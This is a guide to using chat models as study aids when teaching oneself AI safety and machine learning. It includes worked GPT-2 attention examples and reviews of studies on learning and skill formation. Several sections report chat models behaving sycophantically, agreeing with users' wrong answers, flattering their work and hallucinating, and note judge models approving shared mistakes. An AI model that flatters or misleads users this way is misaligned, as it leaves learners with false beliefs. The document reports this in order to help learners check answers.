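# Using chat models as tutors when teaching yourself AI safety and machine learning

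## Who recommends studying with chat models, and what critics fear

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Many people who enter the field teach themselves, outside any university department or AI company. They can now get help from chat models, which are large language models that people use through conversation, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. One of the field's best-known mentors tells newcomers that studying without them is a mistake. Critics say that studying with them leaves people feeling that they understand the material when they have learned little.

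People teaching themselves AI safety and machine learning usually have plenty to read. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists 67 resources, including podcasts and essays such as Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like". 80,000 Hours' *Technical AI safety upskilling resources* also lists courses, including Andrej Karpathy's videos on building neural networks and ARENA, a free set of coding exercises in machine learning for AI safety, which is also taught as an in-person bootcamp.

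A student who gets stuck on a line of linear algebra can ask a teacher at office hours. Someone working through ARENA alone has no teacher to ask, but can search the web, post on a forum or skip the exercise. Much of the disagreement about chat models arises because some people compare them with these options and others compare them with a good teacher.

### Why recalling teaches more than reading a good answer

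A chat model answers questions in seconds, including questions about the paper a learner is reading, if the learner pastes it into the context window (the text the model can take into account at once). The answers are usually clear and well written, but research on memory gives some reason to distrust how good it feels to read them.

Retrieval practice means learning by recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. Someone who closes a paper and writes down how its method works has to rebuild the steps in order, and finds out which ones they can't recall. Reading a clear paragraph about the method doesn't reveal those gaps. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) explains the problem using the psychologists Bjork and Bjork's distinction between retrieval strength, roughly how easily something comes to mind now, and storage strength, how firmly memory holds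 it. Students confuse the two, so they choose comfortable methods that do not work. Koriat and Bjork likewise found that people are strongly overconfident when material feels fluent.

Explaining works as a check for a similar reason. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works, but become much less confident when asked to explain it in detail. A later experiment by Chromik and colleagues is closer to the case of a chat model. People who had read plain explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood it, then did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. A learner can likewise follow every sentence about how a neural network trains and still be unable to predict what doubling one setting would do.

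So the only way to find out what a learner has kept is to give them an unaided test, taken without access to a chat model. Work done with the model open measures the learner and the model together. Researchers who compare studies that used different tests usually report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves an average learner to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.5 SD to about the 69th.

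Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool. This is often sensible, as when someone studying machine learning has a tool format a bibliography, but it hinders learning when the student needed to do the work as practice.

### Who recommends what

Neel Nanda makes the plainest recommendation. He leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in July 2025, he said that people who try to get into a field without using chat models are "making a mistake", because the models lower the barrier to entry. He thought they were bad at expert work but pretty good at junior-level work, and pointed out that junior people are not perfectly reliable either. Models have improved a great deal since then,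 so his estimate of their ability is out of date. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, went further in the episode summary and called chat models a superpower that earlier generations of junior researchers did not have.

Nanda said that people are often too passive when they use chat models. They ask for a summary of a paper, and then have no good way to tell whether they have understood it. He prefers to have the model set questions, and he tells people who are learning to code to write the code themselves. He also told listeners to take his advice with "a mountain of salt", because different people need different advice.

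His scholars at MATS, a research training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, struck him as much better than those of about six months earlier, and he credits better models with a good part of the change. This is one mentor's impression, and he takes on only about eight scholars at a time, so a couple of strong applicants could change that impression. His own mentoring may have improved too. The scholars also had the models at hand while they did research, so their projects could have improved without any of them knowing more.

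Other sources give less detailed advice. One career adviser at 80,000 Hours tells newcomers that models are increasingly good at giving feedback and designing a course of study, but doesn't elaborate. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, which shares code that another mentor's MATS scholars use, lists the AI coding tool Cursor among its useful software, though this advice is about running experiments faster rather than studying.

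BlueDot Impact runs free courses that many newcomers take, but it does not tell them to study with chat models on the pages that present its technical course. *Technical AI Safety* describes 30 hours of work in which participants read, write and meet in groups of around eight, with an AI safety expert leading every discussion. The course outline in *The technical challenge with AI* has no unit on studying with chat models, and no post that BlueDot Impact published on its blog between April and November 2026 mentions the practice in its title.

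BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells people on a 30-hour project to let models write all of their code. It argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should pick the skill they want to train and spend the time on that. This is consistent with Nanda's rule for beginners, because participants are training the skill of choosing experiments and BlueDot Impact expects them to be comfortable coding already. The post's advice on checking that the code runs the intended experiment is weaker. It tells participants to ask the same model for a summary and keep asking questions until they are confident, but a fluent explanation can make them confident whether or not the code is right.

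Lens Academy has gone furthest by putting a chat model inside the course. The free, nonprofit platform teaches why AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic. It combines readings, written exercises and weekly group discussions with the model, which acts as a tutor and answers questions beside the text. *Reflections on Lens Academy* is one participant's account of a six-week course on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The exercises after each chapter had participants first write down everything they remembered without looking back, then say what had confused them and which claims they doubted, and finally explain and evaluate arguments. The tutor clarified terms and hard passages, and commented on written answers.

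The participant had studied alone before and remembered having no structured way to check whether they had absorbed an argument. With the recall exercise coming, they began to read each chapter expecting to have to reconstruct it. The participant was satisfied, but the account includes no test scores. The course also had discussion groups and accountability partners, so it is unclear how much the tutor contributed. The design still deserves attention because it leaves the hard part, reconstructing the chapter, to the learner. Lens Academy's founder, replying to the post, described the philosophy as one of reducing friction, but the platform mostly removes the need to switch between browser tabs.

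### Three objections

The objection about shallow understanding applies even when the model is right. A clear, correct answer can remove the struggle that would have shown learners what they were missing. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* describes a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which the features that make students rate an AI tutor highly, such as smooth conversation and immediate answers, may undermine its teaching. If that is right, a learner's own enthusiasm is poor evidence that the method works. Beginners are also badly placed to notice that they aren't learning. The paper cites Kruger and Dunning's finding that students in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high.

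Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, thinks it is too crude to say that chat models amplify this effect. He reads the evidence as showing that they can improve what people produce while making them worse judges of what they know, and that the usual relation between competence and confidence flattens across skill groups. If so, a mathematician moving into AI safety would have no special protection against misjudging what they know. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chat model with three redesigned versions. Students who used the ordinary one felt they understood the material well but had the lowest measured learning, while a version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains. The problem may be the way chat models answer by default, more than chat models themselves.

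Students share some of these concerns. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) asked physics students whether help from a chat model can leave them with false confidence, and whether help from an instructor can. In the survey, 67% agreed more strongly about the chat model and only 15% about the instructor. These answers are opinions, not measurements, and the comparison is with an instructor, whom someone studying alone doesn't have.

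Chat models also hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. A researcher who knows the field will often catch an invented explanation, but a beginner, who asks because they lack that knowledge, may build months of study on the mistake. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, makes this worse because learners often ask whether their own half-right ideas are correct. The writer Ben Stolovitz, quoted in Willison (2025), says that ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations. Stolovitz still uses chat models to find sources that his own searches miss.

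Scott Young, who writes about self-directed learning, replies that nearly every source is fallible, and that learners can ask for things that are hard to produce but easy to check, such as the primary sources behind a claim. He concedes that explanations cannot be checked in the same way, but thinks they are reasonably reliable, or at least better than the typical internet search most people would otherwise use. For someone with no teacher, that is the right comparison. Learners can also check a fair amount in machine learning by running code or testing a claim about matrices on a small example by hand. Conceptual claims about why a safety technique matters are harder to test. Better models weaken the objection about hallucination but do not prevent shallow understanding. They could even make it worse, since an answer that is nearly always right gives the learner less reason to work anything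 out.

The last worry is that learners won't develop skills. Bergstrom and West, who teach at the University of Washington, point out that students who write an essay learn to do research, read primary texts, organise an argument and find out what they think. Students who have a model write the essay get the text without learning any of that. In machine learning, the closest equivalent is debugging. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that a faulty training run often performs badly without producing an error message, and he included tracking down such faults among the skills that AI companies hire for. A learner who asks a model to fix every fault gets working code but doesn't practise finding faults.

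Experienced programmers risk losing a skill through disuse, but beginners may never develop it, which is harder to notice because they have no earlier level to compare with. This would also be a problem for AI safety, because a researcher who cannot read an experiment's code without a model's help is in a weak position to check the model.

Young responds by separating necessary effort from unnecessary effort. Learners need to attend to facts, practise, recall and notice gaps in what they know, but a chat model can spare them the unnecessary effort caused by bad explanations, exercises at the wrong level and hours without feedback. The distinction is sound, though Young acknowledges that it is hard to apply because researchers dispute which effort is necessary and learners understand the matter poorly. Even a conscientious learner can therefore cut out effort they need.

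### A tutor for someone who already has a course

Young takes a position between the enthusiasts and the critics, calling AI a potentially great tutor but a mediocre teacher. Precise questions get better answers, so a learner who knows where they are stuck gets a lot out of a chat model. One who doesn't know what to ask and expects to be taught will usually do better with a textbook or course.

Julian Gould, a mathematician, reports the same split from his own experience in *Thoughts on Learning from LLMs* and tries to explain it. He found chat models excellent on specific questions, even clumsily worded ones, but asking "Help me understand graph neural networks" didn't help him much.

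In his explanation, a subject is a network in which each node is a small concept and arrows show which concepts depend on which. Principal component analysis, a method for summarising data in fewer dimensions, depends on the singular value decomposition, a way of factoring a matrix, so an arrow runs from the decomposition to the method. A topic is a group of nodes, and "dimensionality reduction" is a topic that contains both of these concepts. When a learner asks about a whole subject, a model returns a list of topics in haphazard order. When the learner asks about one of those topics, it returns a list of subtopics, and the learner follows one branch to the bottom before starting the next.

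The bundles don't follow the arrows, so foundations come at the bottom of each descent or the model leaves them out, and Gould tends to run out of patience before he reaches them. He ends up knowing the subject's vocabulary but little of its foundations, and fears that the model is training him to be a "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a language model that strings words together without understanding them. He accepts that learning need not proceed strictly from first principles, since mathematicians often pick up words first and learn their meaning later, and a good textbook allows for that. But choosing and ordering topics takes judgement, which Gould found hard to acquire when he wrote a book, and which a beginner is unlikely to have. He expects models to get better at this.

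For someone learning AI safety, much then depends on the materials they already have. ARENA provides a selected set of exercises in numbered chapters, which leaves a chat model the job that Young and Gould both think it does well. With a list of 67 resources, someone still has to decide what to read first, and according to Gould, that is the decision a beginner should be most reluctant to leave to the model.

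## Reading papers and learning mathematics with a chat model

Nanda set out the most detailed version of the method in September 2025, in a guide for people who want to start research in mechanistic interpretability. He advises them to study full-time for at most a month before moving on to small research projects, and to use chat models throughout.

### From the syllabus to the exercises

A learner is better off with a syllabus written by a person, such as Nanda's, which includes a video series on linear algebra, selected chapters of ARENA, a handful of core techniques and a small transformer (the neural network design behind chat models) that the learner codes from scratch. Young's experience suggests why a model is a worse source. He spent hours adjusting prompts to get a course on the transformer, and the model kept covering the latest optimisations before it had explained attention,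 the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. Newer models may do better, but good syllabuses written by people are already available for free.

Next, the learner puts the source in the context window. Nanda suggests uploading the paper or pasting in its whole text, along with the source code of any library the questions are about. The model can then answer from the paper, and the learner can ask where in the paper the answer is.

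Thomas (2026), in *How To Use AI for the Ancient Art of Close Reading*, describes two people who read with a chat model, one working through a book and the other through a dense machine learning paper. The second reader went through the paper's mathematics and code, then built a small interactive picture to get a feel for the idea. Thomas reports that neither ran into hallucinations and attributes this to having the text in context and letting the model search the web. This is weak evidence, since both were skilled readers and the account would not include hallucinations they failed to notice.

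Nanda then recommends putting very little effort into most papers and a lot into a few. For most, the learner gets a summary from the model, asks some questions and decides whether to go further. They should read at least one paper in full, with the chat open beside it, and ask a question whenever they get confused. Afterwards they write their own summary, including why the paper exists and what problem it was meant to solve.

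*Learning with LLMs*, a blog post by a researcher with a physics background, is more critical of summaries. It argues that condensing a text is part of understanding it, so a model that writes the summary takes that work away from the reader. The two positions are compatible if the model's summary only helps the learner choose what to read, and the learner summarises anything they want to remember. For full readings, Thomas also suggests telling the model not to give spoilers. Otherwise an answer about the second page may give away an argument the reader was about to work out.

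After each paper or new concept, the learner explains it back to the model in their own words and asks for criticism. For the core techniques, Nanda has learners put a survey of the field in the context window, describe each technique, and revise until the description is right. Explaining is retrieval practice only if the learner closes the source first, though it needs to stay in the model's context window.

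Exercises come last, and Nanda suggests giving the model a long technical paper on the internals of transformers and asking it to write problems that test the reader's intuitions. For linear algebra, he wants learners to be able to say what a change of basis is for and how a low-rank matrix differs from a full-rank one. He mentions that some people enjoy multiple-choice quizzes. Open questions are a better test because, as *Learning with LLMs* points out, it is easier to recognize a right answer than to produce one.

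Young found another weakness when he had a model drill him in Macedonian grammar. After about an hour, the exercises were repeating a few sentence patterns. To solve this, he listed words and grammar patterns first and had the model write exercises from the list. For a technical subject, he would similarly collect the types of problem he wanted to learn and ask for variations.

The guide also recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Nanda warned that these recommendations would go out of date fast, and newer models have since replaced all three. The guide's techniques don't depend on which model the learner uses.

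### Why the learner's answer becomes someone else's

Nanda thinks chat models are bad at giving critical feedback, so he tells learners who want an explanation checked to hide that they wrote it. They can present it as the work of a friend who wants brutal honesty and will be offended by anything less, or as a claim they saw somewhere that looks wrong. A sycophantic model tends to answer yes to "Is my explanation right?" because the user seems to want that answer. When the user seems to want criticism instead, the same tendency leads the model to look for mistakes.

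Experiments support this idea. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), models often gave more positive feedback on a passage when the prompt suggested that the user had written it or really liked it, and more negative feedback when the prompt suggested that the user disliked it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions along with a user's belief in a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the prompt attributed the belief to "I" rather than "they". Claiming to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, so telling a model that you are new to a subject won't keep it from agreeing with your mistakes.

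Those models are now old. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 more recent ones on 42,000 factual questions, and every model moved towards the answer the user suggested. On science and technology questions, a wrong suggestion made the models abandon about 15% of the answers they otherwise got right. Larger models were less susceptible to these suggestions.

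Moving the claim to a third party helped less than Nanda's advice might suggest. Wrong answers cut accuracy by 16 percentage points when they were credited to an expert and by 29 when they were phrased as "we think". Answers credited to another AI had the least effect of any outside source. A learner who uses Nanda's prompts should therefore avoid "we" and shouldn't make the imaginary author an expert. The models had to answer in a word or phrase without reasoning, so the figures may not hold for an ordinary conversation in which the model works through the problem.

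The newest models are still sensitive to wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, including recent ones from the largest companies, about personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Saying "I've settled on" an option raised agreement by 24 points over a neutral question. Nearly every model also agreed more with a tentative "maybe?" than with a confident "right?". Seo and colleagues found the reverse on factual questions, where unsure users swayed the models least. Since the evidence on tone is mixed, a learner who wants an independent answer should open a new chat and ask without offering a view.

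Nanda's prompts also have a drawback. If a user's dislike makes feedback more negative, a prompt that calls the author a moron (one of his suggestions) may produce objections to a correct explanation, and the learner may give up a right idea. In *SWAY* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and could backfire, while having them consider the opposite assumption worked far better. A learner can adapt this by asking for the best case for the explanation as well as the best case against it. With either kind of prompt, the learner still needs to check each criticism.

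### An example: the rank of an attention head

Suppose that a learner is studying GPT-2 Small, an old language model that is small enough for beginners to experiment on. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers. An attention head is a component that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, each 768 by 64. Leaving aside scaling and bias terms, the score between two tokens with lists x and y is

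score = (x W_Q)(y W_K)ᵀ = x (W_Q W_Kᵀ) yᵀ

The matrix in the middle, W_Q W_Kᵀ, is the head's query-key matrix. It is 768 by 768.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The learner closes the page and writes that the query-key matrix has full rank because it is 768 by 768, and that the head therefore needs 768 × 768 = 589,824 parameters to store it. This is a natural mistake, because a square matrix of random numbers almost always has full rank.

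The learner then gives the model this explanation as something they saw online, adds that it seems off, and asks what the writer missed. It is worth asking for the location of the error before the correction, much like the guided hints that Eleftheriou and colleagues tested. A good criticism would go roughly as follows. The size of a matrix only sets an upper limit on its rank, and the explanation ignores how this matrix arises. It is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix. The first one squeezes 768 numbers into 64, and nothing that happens afterwards can restore what was lost. So

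rank(W_Q W_Kᵀ) ≤ 64

and the head needs only 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 parameters, a sixth of the learner's figure. The correction also changes what the learner should believe about the head. At least 704 of the 768 directions in a token's list have no effect on the score when that token supplies the query. A researcher can then ask which directions the head does use, a question that would make little sense if it had full rank.

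The learner can check this on GPT-2's weights. The code stores each layer's query, key and value weights for all twelve heads side by side, so the first head's query weights are columns 0 to 63 and its key weights are columns 768 to 831.

```python
import torch
from transformers import GPT2Model

W = GPT2Model.from_pretrained("gpt2").h[0].attn.c_attn.weight.detach().double()
W_Q = W[:, 0:64]
W_K = W[:, 768:832]
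W_QK = W_Q @ W_K.T

print(W_QK.shape)                           # 768 by 768
print(torch.linalg.matrix_rank(W_QK))       # no more than 64
print(W_Q.numel() + W_K.numel())            # 98304

R = torch.randn(768, 768).double()
print(torch.linalg.matrix_rank(R))          # 768
```

The learner should write down a prediction for each line before running it. The last two lines are a control that rules out the function returning a small number for every matrix. They also show where the original intuition came from. Printing only the shape would have been a bad check, because the shape would be 768 by 768 even if the learner's wrong explanation were right.

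A follow-up exercise can show whether the learner understood the argument or only memorised the number 64. For a text of 100 tokens, the head's raw scores form a 100-by-100 table. What is the highest rank this table can have, and does the same limit apply to the attention weights? The table of raw scores is again a product through 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. But GPT-2 then blocks each token from drawing on later ones and turns the remaining scores in each row into positive weights that add up to one. The resulting table is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal, so it always has full rank, which here is 100.

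### Checking an explanation

In that example the learner was wrong and the model was right. When the model is wrong, it is hard to tell from the writing. Young observes that a person's careful-looking essay usually contains fewer mistakes than their offhand remarks, but models are just as likely to hallucinate when they write in a meticulous style.

When a model makes claims about what a paper found or argued, Nanda suggests asking it for supporting quotations and checking that they are real and make sense. He admits that he often doesn't bother, because the best models are now pretty good. A beginner should still search for the quoted sentence and read the paragraph around it, because even a genuine quotation may not support the model's conclusion. For example, a model could correctly quote a line giving the size of the query-key matrix and then wrongly say that the matrix has full rank.

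Code is a better check when a claim predicts a number, but it tests only the cases that the learner runs. The code above, for example, covers one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. If the model writes the test, the test can also repeat the model's mistake.

Learners can check a chat model's mathematical explanation by working through the derivation, and a tiny example done by hand is often enough to show why a result holds. For example, multiplying a column containing 1, 2 and 3 by a row containing 4, 5 and 6 gives a 3-by-3 matrix with rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Every row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank 1 despite its size. This takes a minute and teaches more than other checks, because the learner has to do the reasoning.

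A short calculation can't settle many questions in AI safety, such as why researchers lost interest in a method or whether an experiment supports the claim that a model is deceptive. The learner can go back to the sources or ask someone who works in the field. Most people studying alone will also ask a second model.

### When two models agree

Nanda recommends asking several leading models the same question, then giving one model's answer to another to assess and merge. He writes that if a point appears in both of the original answers, it is probably not a hallucination. Such agreement would be a very strong test if models made unrelated mistakes.

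When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

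Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by about two percentage points in the first dataset and seven in the second. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern has held, today's best models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes than weaker pairs were.

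An invented example shows how much this weakens Nanda's rule. If two models each get 10% of multiple-choice questions wrong, their errors are unrelated, and each picks at random among three wrong options when it errs, an answer they share will be wrong about 0.4% of the time. But hard questions are hard for both models. If, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, a shared answer will be wrong about 3.4% of the time. Nanda's "probably" still holds, since 3.4% is well below 10%, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

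The rule probably works best against random fabrications, since two models are unlikely to make up the same non-existent paper. It works less well against misleading explanations that appear on hundreds of websites, which both models may repeat and which are a greater danger to a beginner.

Asking one model to grade another's answer has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. An objection from the second model is more useful than its approval, since it gives the learner a specific point to look up or work out. The learner should collect both answers before showing either model what the other wrote, or the second answer won't be independent.

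### How often current models go wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. All five could solve every group of related questions at least once, so they were able to answer them, but not reliably.

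The questions test elementary skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions, and Kelly and colleagues built them from prompts that at least one model had already failed, so these error rates don't measure how often models explain machine learning wrongly. But because results differed between one try and several, learners can check an explanation by asking again in a new chat, changing the numbers or the wording, and distrusting the explanation if it changes too. A stable answer proves less, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

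Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The examples include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a photograph and naming the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

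Machine learning papers often present their main results in graphs, and reading one can require matching a coloured line to its label or seeing which of two curves is higher. A learner who pastes in only a paper's text may be asking about a figure the model never received. It is safer for the learner to read the axes and curves, write down what they show, and then ask the model whether the paper's conclusion follows. If the paper also gives the results in a table, the learner can check their reading against it.

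## Learning to write machine learning code without handing it over

A chat model can answer a coding exercise with a complete solution, which lets the learner move on without practising. This is less of a problem when it explains a paper, because the learner still has to follow the explanation. In his guide, Nanda therefore recommends Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, for research code, but not for study. For ARENA, he allows only a chat model in the browser, used as a tutor, and no copied code.

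A model in a browser tab can't change the learner's file or complete a line before the learner has thought about it. Being able to code without a model also matters later, for checking research results. Nanda suggests that before researchers write up results, they reimplement by hand any key experiment that a model mostly coded, in case the model introduced a bug.

### Rules for ARENA exercises

ARENA comes with a solution to every exercise, so learners could look up the answers even before they had chat models. In 2025, a graduate of the in-person bootcamp advised people working through the material alone not to open the solution for anything important, such as attention, until they are really stuck. The graduate suggested that they then work out which piece of information they are missing, take only that piece from the solution, and solve the rest themselves.

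A chat model suits this rule because it can supply one piece without showing the others. Its hint may be wrong, so it makes sense to ask the model while stuck and then compare the finished code with ARENA's solution. The graduate also pointed out that people at the bootcamp code in pairs for six or seven hours a day and can ask a teaching assistant when both partners are lost. Someone working alone can expect to get stuck more often and for longer, which is the best reason to use a chat model.

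Some code isn't worth struggling over. The graduate thought it was fine to read the solution for logging, which records how a training run is going, and remember how it works. A commenter went further and called logging and plotting ideal jobs for a model. The learner can highlight the training loop in Cursor, ask for the logging code and check the result. This breaks Nanda's browser-only rule but still serves its purpose, provided the learner decides before starting which parts of the exercise are for practice.

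Specific limits may be easier to keep than good intentions. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a pilot in which 16 students in a master's course on data analysis and machine learning used an AI coach under four rules. In each session, they could ask for at most 25 hints and use the AI for at most 15 minutes. They also had to write a few reflections before they finished and tag any code the AI supplied. A pilot this small can't show which rule helps, if any does. But tagging code takes little effort, and a week later the learner can use the tags to find functions to rewrite from memory.

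### An example: masking after the softmax

A learner who builds a transformer from scratch has to write a causal mask, the code that stops each token from drawing on later ones. The softmax is the function that turns a row of scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token i = exp(score i) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens in the row)

Suppose the learner applies the softmax first and then sets the weights on later tokens to zero. In a text of three tokens whose scores are all 0, the softmax at the second position gives each token a weight of 1/3. The mask then removes the third weight, and the remaining two add up to 2/3 instead of 1. In the correct order, the mask replaces the third score with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

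The faulty code runs without an error and returns a table of the right shape. A worse problem than the missing third is that the blocked token still affects the result, because the softmax divided by a total that included it. If the blocked token's score rises from 0 to log 4, the other two weights each fall from 1/3 to 1/6. A transformer learns by predicting the next token, and this mistake leaks information about the token it is supposed to predict.

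If the learner writes "This attention function fails its test. Fix it," the model corrects the order, the test passes, and the learner may never find out what was wrong. The learner would learn more by writing "My attention weights at the second position add up to 2/3 instead of 1. Don't write code or tell me the fix. Ask me one question that would help me find the step responsible." To write this, the learner must already have printed the weights and noticed that they don't add up to 1, which is a good part of debugging. A helpful reply would ask which scores the softmax included in its total. If that isn't enough, the learner can ask whether a mask should act on scores or on weights, and still write the correction without help.

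The learner can then test both versions by changing a score that the second token must not use:

```python
import math
import torch

blocked = torch.triu(torch.ones(3, 3), diagonal=1).bool()

def mask_last(scores):      # the mistake
    return torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1).masked_fill(blocked, 0.0)

def mask_first(scores):     # the correction
    return torch.softmax(scores.masked_fill(blocked, float("-inf")), dim=-1)

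a = torch.zeros(3, 3)
b = a.clone()
b[1, 2] = math.log(4)

print(mask_last(a)[1], mask_last(b)[1])      # 1/3, 1/3, 0 becomes 1/6, 1/6, 0
print(mask_first(a)[1], mask_first(b)[1])    # 1/2, 1/2, 0 both times
```

A good follow-up question is whether dividing each row by its sum would also fix the faulty version. It would, because the total that included the blocked token cancels out, so a weight of 1/3 divided by the row's sum of 2/3 becomes 1/2. This fix fails only when a blocked score is so large that the computer rounds the permitted weights to zero and then has to divide zero by zero.

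### What developers learned with an assistant at hand

Shen and Tamkin (January 2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested almost exactly this choice in a randomised experiment. They gave 52 developers two tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none had used before. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution on request. All the developers could search the web and were told to work as fast as they could, with a limit of 35 minutes. They then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

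The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. That difference of 0.738 SD puts the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group, if scores follow a bell curve. AI users finished the tasks in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Quiz scores differed most on debugging questions. The typical participant without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and several of the errors that AI users didn't run into involved ideas that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned by resolving those errors themselves.

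Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding, so they were new to Trio but already knew how to program. They are fairly similar to a software developer starting ARENA, and less so to someone learning Python along the way.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users at work and sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns.

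| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
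| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Growing reliance | Started with a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The table fits the advice to ask for hints instead of repairs, but it is weak evidence that some habits are better than others, because each group had only two to seven people and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Developers who already understood concurrent programming may have needed to ask only conceptual questions, while those who were lost may have kept asking for fixes. The top score comes from two people, so it is no reason to start by generating the code. People who asked for code with an explanation scored 68% and people who asked only conceptual questions scored 65%, about the same as the group that had no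 assistant.

In an early pilot, 35% of the participants whom Shen and Tamkin had told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after more explicit warnings. These participants were paid and had little reason to care about Trio, but a learner who plans to work without AI should probably still close the chat tab.

### Would faster work or a better model change the result?

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people who hand a whole problem to a model learn much less, but he disputes the study's conclusion about speed. Half of the AI users retyped some or all of the generated code by hand, and he calculates that the rest were 25% faster than the group without AI. He is right to warn against using the study to argue that AI doesn't save time, although excluding people based on their behavior loses the protection of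 random assignment. His objection doesn't change the quiz results. People who retyped code scored no better than people who pasted it, so a learner who copies a model's answer line by line can follow Nanda's rule to the letter and still learn no more than by pasting.

Goedecke also argues that someone who learns less from each task may learn more overall by doing more tasks. If the quiz measures what people learned, AI users learned roughly three quarters as much per task, so they would need to do about a third more tasks to catch up. At the average speeds in the study, they would do about 9% more in the same time. If Goedecke's 25% means a quarter less time per task, they would do about a third more and roughly catch up. ARENA is a poor place to try this, since later exercises depend on mastery of the earlier ones. Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working painstakingly through code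 by hand.

His point that engineers earn their pay by delivering working code is true but doesn't apply to someone doing exercises. He is also right that GPT-4o was already an old model, and a current one might explain Trio better. But a current model could hardly have made delegation much easier, because GPT-4o could already write correct code for both tasks. Newer tools that edit files directly require even less work from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared such an agent with a chat that gave only high-level syntax, and concluded that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

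### The Munich trial

A larger trial found no such harm. Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) gave students in an introductory course 90 minutes to write a program that adds numbers on several threads at once. Some students used Iris, a tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions, some used unrestricted ChatGPT, and some worked without AI. According to TUM's *Study Results*, 452 students took part and 275 remained after the team applied its quality filters.

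ChatGPT users averaged 72% on the exercise, Iris users 57.5% and students without AI 30%. All three groups improved on the knowledge test, but they didn't differ significantly from each other on it or in understanding code. With about 90 students per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 SD, but would very probably have detected one as large as Shen and Tamkin's if the tests were equally sensitive. The loss of 177 students is a bigger worry, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

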